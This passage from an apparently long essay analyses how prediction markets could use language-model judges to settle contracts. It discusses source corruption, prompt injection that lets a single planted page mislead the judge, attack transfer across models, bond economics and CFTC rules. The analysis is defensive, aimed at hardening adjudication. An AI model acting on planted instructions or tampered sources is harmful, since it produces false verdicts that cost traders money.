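A probability can't move by more than 1, so one source can't shift the estimate by more than its own weight. With *n* equally weighted sources, the limit is 1/*n*.

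If nine of ten equally weighted sources report that a bridge has reopened, the estimate is 0.9. Corrupting one source can lower it only to 0.8, so the verdict stays "Yes". But if the sources split six to four, corrupting two of the six lowers the estimate from 0.6 to 0.4 and reverses the verdict. The bound gives the least protection in close disputes, which are the ones most likely to need an adjudicator.

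The proof assumes that the sources are independent, and the post acknowledges that they may not be. If five of the nine favorable reports rewrite one news agency's story, whoever corrupts that agency can move the estimate from 0.9 to 0.4. The proof also assumes that the model averages its sources. In Shah and Ozgur's experiment, one false article at the top of the search results sharply reduced GPT-5's accuracy, which suggests that the model may not average them. An injected instruction could also bypass the averaging.

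A second result in the post relaxes the assumption of a simple average. It still assumes that the signals are independent of one another once the truth is known, and that the attacker can't see the other signals before tampering. The second condition is hard to meet when the other signals are public news reports.

A commenter objected that the number of websites reporting something does not indicate whether it is true. The author replied that the framework can treat an unreliable source like a manipulated one. That works only if such sources are few and unrelated. The commenter also argued that an operator who can list trustworthy sources could use them directly, without a language model. That is correct for a temperature or a price, and ordinary software is safer in those cases. A model is still useful when the trusted sources are news articles that need interpreting.

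### Hiding the choice of model, and keeping stakes small

An operator could also make the judge harder to study by publishing a list of five models and drawing one at random after trading has closed. If an attack worked on only one of the five, its chance of success would fall by 80%. But attacks often transfer from one model to another. At a transfer rate of 60%, within the range that Maloyan and Namiot measured, the chance falls by much less:

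0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 of the original chance

That is a reduction of about a third. Traders would also lose some of the predictability that Hall values, and they would need proof that the operator had not chosen the model after seeing its answer. The draw should come after the system has saved its evidence, so that nobody can tailor a page to the chosen model. All five models could vote instead, but the models in Kota's panel shared most of their errors.

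Keeping stakes small is a simpler protection. Hall recommends starting with low-stakes contracts to build a track record, which would also limit *G* while operators learn how their judges fail. The record would be reassuring about ordinary errors but much less so about attacks, because nobody has a reason to spend $10,000 attacking a market worth $2,000. A judge that settles thousands of small markets without trouble could therefore still be unsafe for a large one.

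The size of a market is also an imperfect measure of what an attacker could gain. The outstanding contracts that would change hands are a better guide than trading volume, but traders may also have bets on the same event elsewhere, or an insurance policy that depends on the same reading. The forum post describes a failed attempt in September 2024 in which someone spent about $7 million to push down a price on Polymarket, hoping to win about $1.5 million in a second market whose outcome depended on that price. The plan could make sense because the contracts bought with the $7 million kept some of their value, so the cost was only the loss on them.

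### Making corruption cost more than it yields

Designers of blockchain oracles often consider an oracle safe only if corrupting it costs more than an attacker would gain. Kota cites losses of more than $400 million in 2022 from attacks on oracles used in decentralised finance, which provides loans and trading through automated contracts.

Liu and colleagues apply that standard to each disputed market separately. Their protocol estimates what an attacker could gain from a false verdict, and voters must together commit enough of their own money to cover it. Suppose a false verdict would gain $3 million and an outcome needs 65% of the committed money to win. Voters would have to commit at least $4.6 million, so that the winning side had $3 million to lose. If they commit less, the market does not go to a vote.

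Anyone who thinks the vote was wrong can post a bond and appeal to a more trusted reviewer. If the reviewer agrees, the voters who backed the false outcome lose their money, which the protocol uses to compensate the affected traders. UMA penalizes voters in the minority, so when an attacker wins a vote, the honest voters are penalized. Liu and colleagues object that UMA's main deterrent, a fall in its token's price, is not tied to the gain from a particular market and compensates nobody.

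In a simulation based on past Polymarket and UMA data, attracting enough voters was fairly cheap. For 99% of the markets that the protocol admitted, the necessary rewards were at most about $120 under the main assumptions and below $500 when checking the facts was expensive. These figures exclude markets for which the voters could not raise enough money. The guarantee also requires a final reviewer who can be trusted to be honest and competent.

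Language models don't fit this scheme well. Nobody can bribe a model, but because nobody can fine it either, a company or trader would have to put up money behind its verdicts and would then have a financial interest in defending them. The scheme also punishes dishonest voters but not people who tamper with the sources those voters rely on. If someone heats a thermometer and every voter faithfully reports its reading, no voter has done anything that deserves a penalty.

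### Bonds, challenge periods and approved proposers

Polymarket's existing safeguards are weaker versions of the same idea. With the usual $750 bond, a false proposal that would earn *G* if nobody objected breaks even when its chance of escaping notice is:

750 ÷ (*G* + 750)

If the gain is $21,000, the proposal is profitable once it has a 3.4% chance of escaping notice. For a gain of $1 million, a chance below 0.1% is enough. A fixed bond therefore deters less as a market grows, and protection depends mainly on the people watching. UMA lets platforms adjust both the bond and the length of the challenge period, so a platform could increase them for larger markets. But a very high bond would exclude honest objectors, because they have to match it.

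A challenge period helps only if someone can find the evidence in time, and two hours was too short in the Myrnohrad case. An operator could set a longer period for markets that depend on a single source, but winners would then wait longer. Publishing the model's reasons would help objectors use that time, though it would also help attackers.

Proposers on UMA's approved list risk losing future rewards as well as their bond. That discourages cheating as long as those rewards exceed what one false proposal could earn, which is doubtful for the largest markets. The addresses on the first list had made 96% of recent proposals. The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) reports that the list included employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA. Critics called the list a step towards centralisation and argued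 that clearer market rules would prevent more disputes. The list leaves fewer people to corrupt, but corrupting a proposer is not enough by itself because anyone can still dispute the proposer's answer.

Appeals to human reviewers are most valuable when the reviewers have no bets on the outcome and collect their own evidence. Traders must be able to start an appeal themselves, because a system that escalates only when its models disagree may miss a successful attack. A refundable bond for each appeal would discourage losing traders from appealing just to delay payment, and the platform could waive it for small bettors with strong evidence.

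### What American regulation adds

American law already requires every registered exchange to list "only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation," in the words of a March 2026 advisory quoted by InGame. In that advisory, the staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges, warned about sports contracts that depend on an injury or on the action of one person, such as a referee. The same reasoning would apply to a contract that depends on one thermometer or one editable map, or whose judge can be misled by a single planted page.

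The rule's reach is limited. *The Challenges Of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation* (Ledgerwood, Li and Orlov, 2026) describes a trader who bet more than $30,000 in the hours before American forces captured Maduro. The trader collected over $400,000 on a Polymarket exchange that is not registered with the CFTC.

Detection is also difficult on registered exchanges. Investigators normally look for trading that departs from a usual pattern, but many event contracts are unique and last only weeks, so they have no usual pattern. The people able to influence the outcome also differ from contract to contract. Ledgerwood and colleagues warn that relying on complaints from losing traders would produce many false alarms. Still, exchanges catch some cases. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2026) describes one in which an exchange spotted suspicious trading, investigated it and referred it to the CFTC,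 which brought an enforcement action.

In June 2026 the CFTC proposed a rule on event contracts, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*. It set out how the agency would decide whether a contract on war, terrorism, assassination, gaming or illegal activity was contrary to the public interest. Threats to market integrity were among the factors it would consider. The comment period closed on 27 July.

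The CFTC approved the final rule on 4 December (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). It takes effect 60 days after official publication, according to Gayed's *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (2026). Under the rule, the agency first checks whether a contract's settlement depends on an event within one of the listed activities. If it does, the agency reviews whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. This replaces the approach of a 2024 proposal, which would have banned all such contracts and which the agency withdrew in February 2026.

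Under the new rule, review depends mostly on a contract's subject. A contract on the capture of a town would presumably qualify because it concerns war, but one on the temperature in Paris would not, even if the thermometer were easy to reach. The older rule against contracts that are easy to manipulate therefore remains the main protection against a weak source or judge. In August KPMG (2026) said that later rules might cover blockchain-based markets and the agency's core principles, which include that older rule. In September Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, accused industry-friendly regulators of misapplying the law and burdening themselves with red tape.

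Another new rule may do more to deter attacks. From 29 January 2027, exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). Dai and colleagues could follow each account's profits on a public blockchain but could not see who owned the account. Knowing the owner makes a penalty possible, though the penalty may still need to be large. If an attack on a bet like the one in Paris is certain to work and has other costs of $1,000, a $50,000 penalty deters it only when the chance of being caught is above 41%. With a $500,000 penalty, a chance of about 4% is enough.
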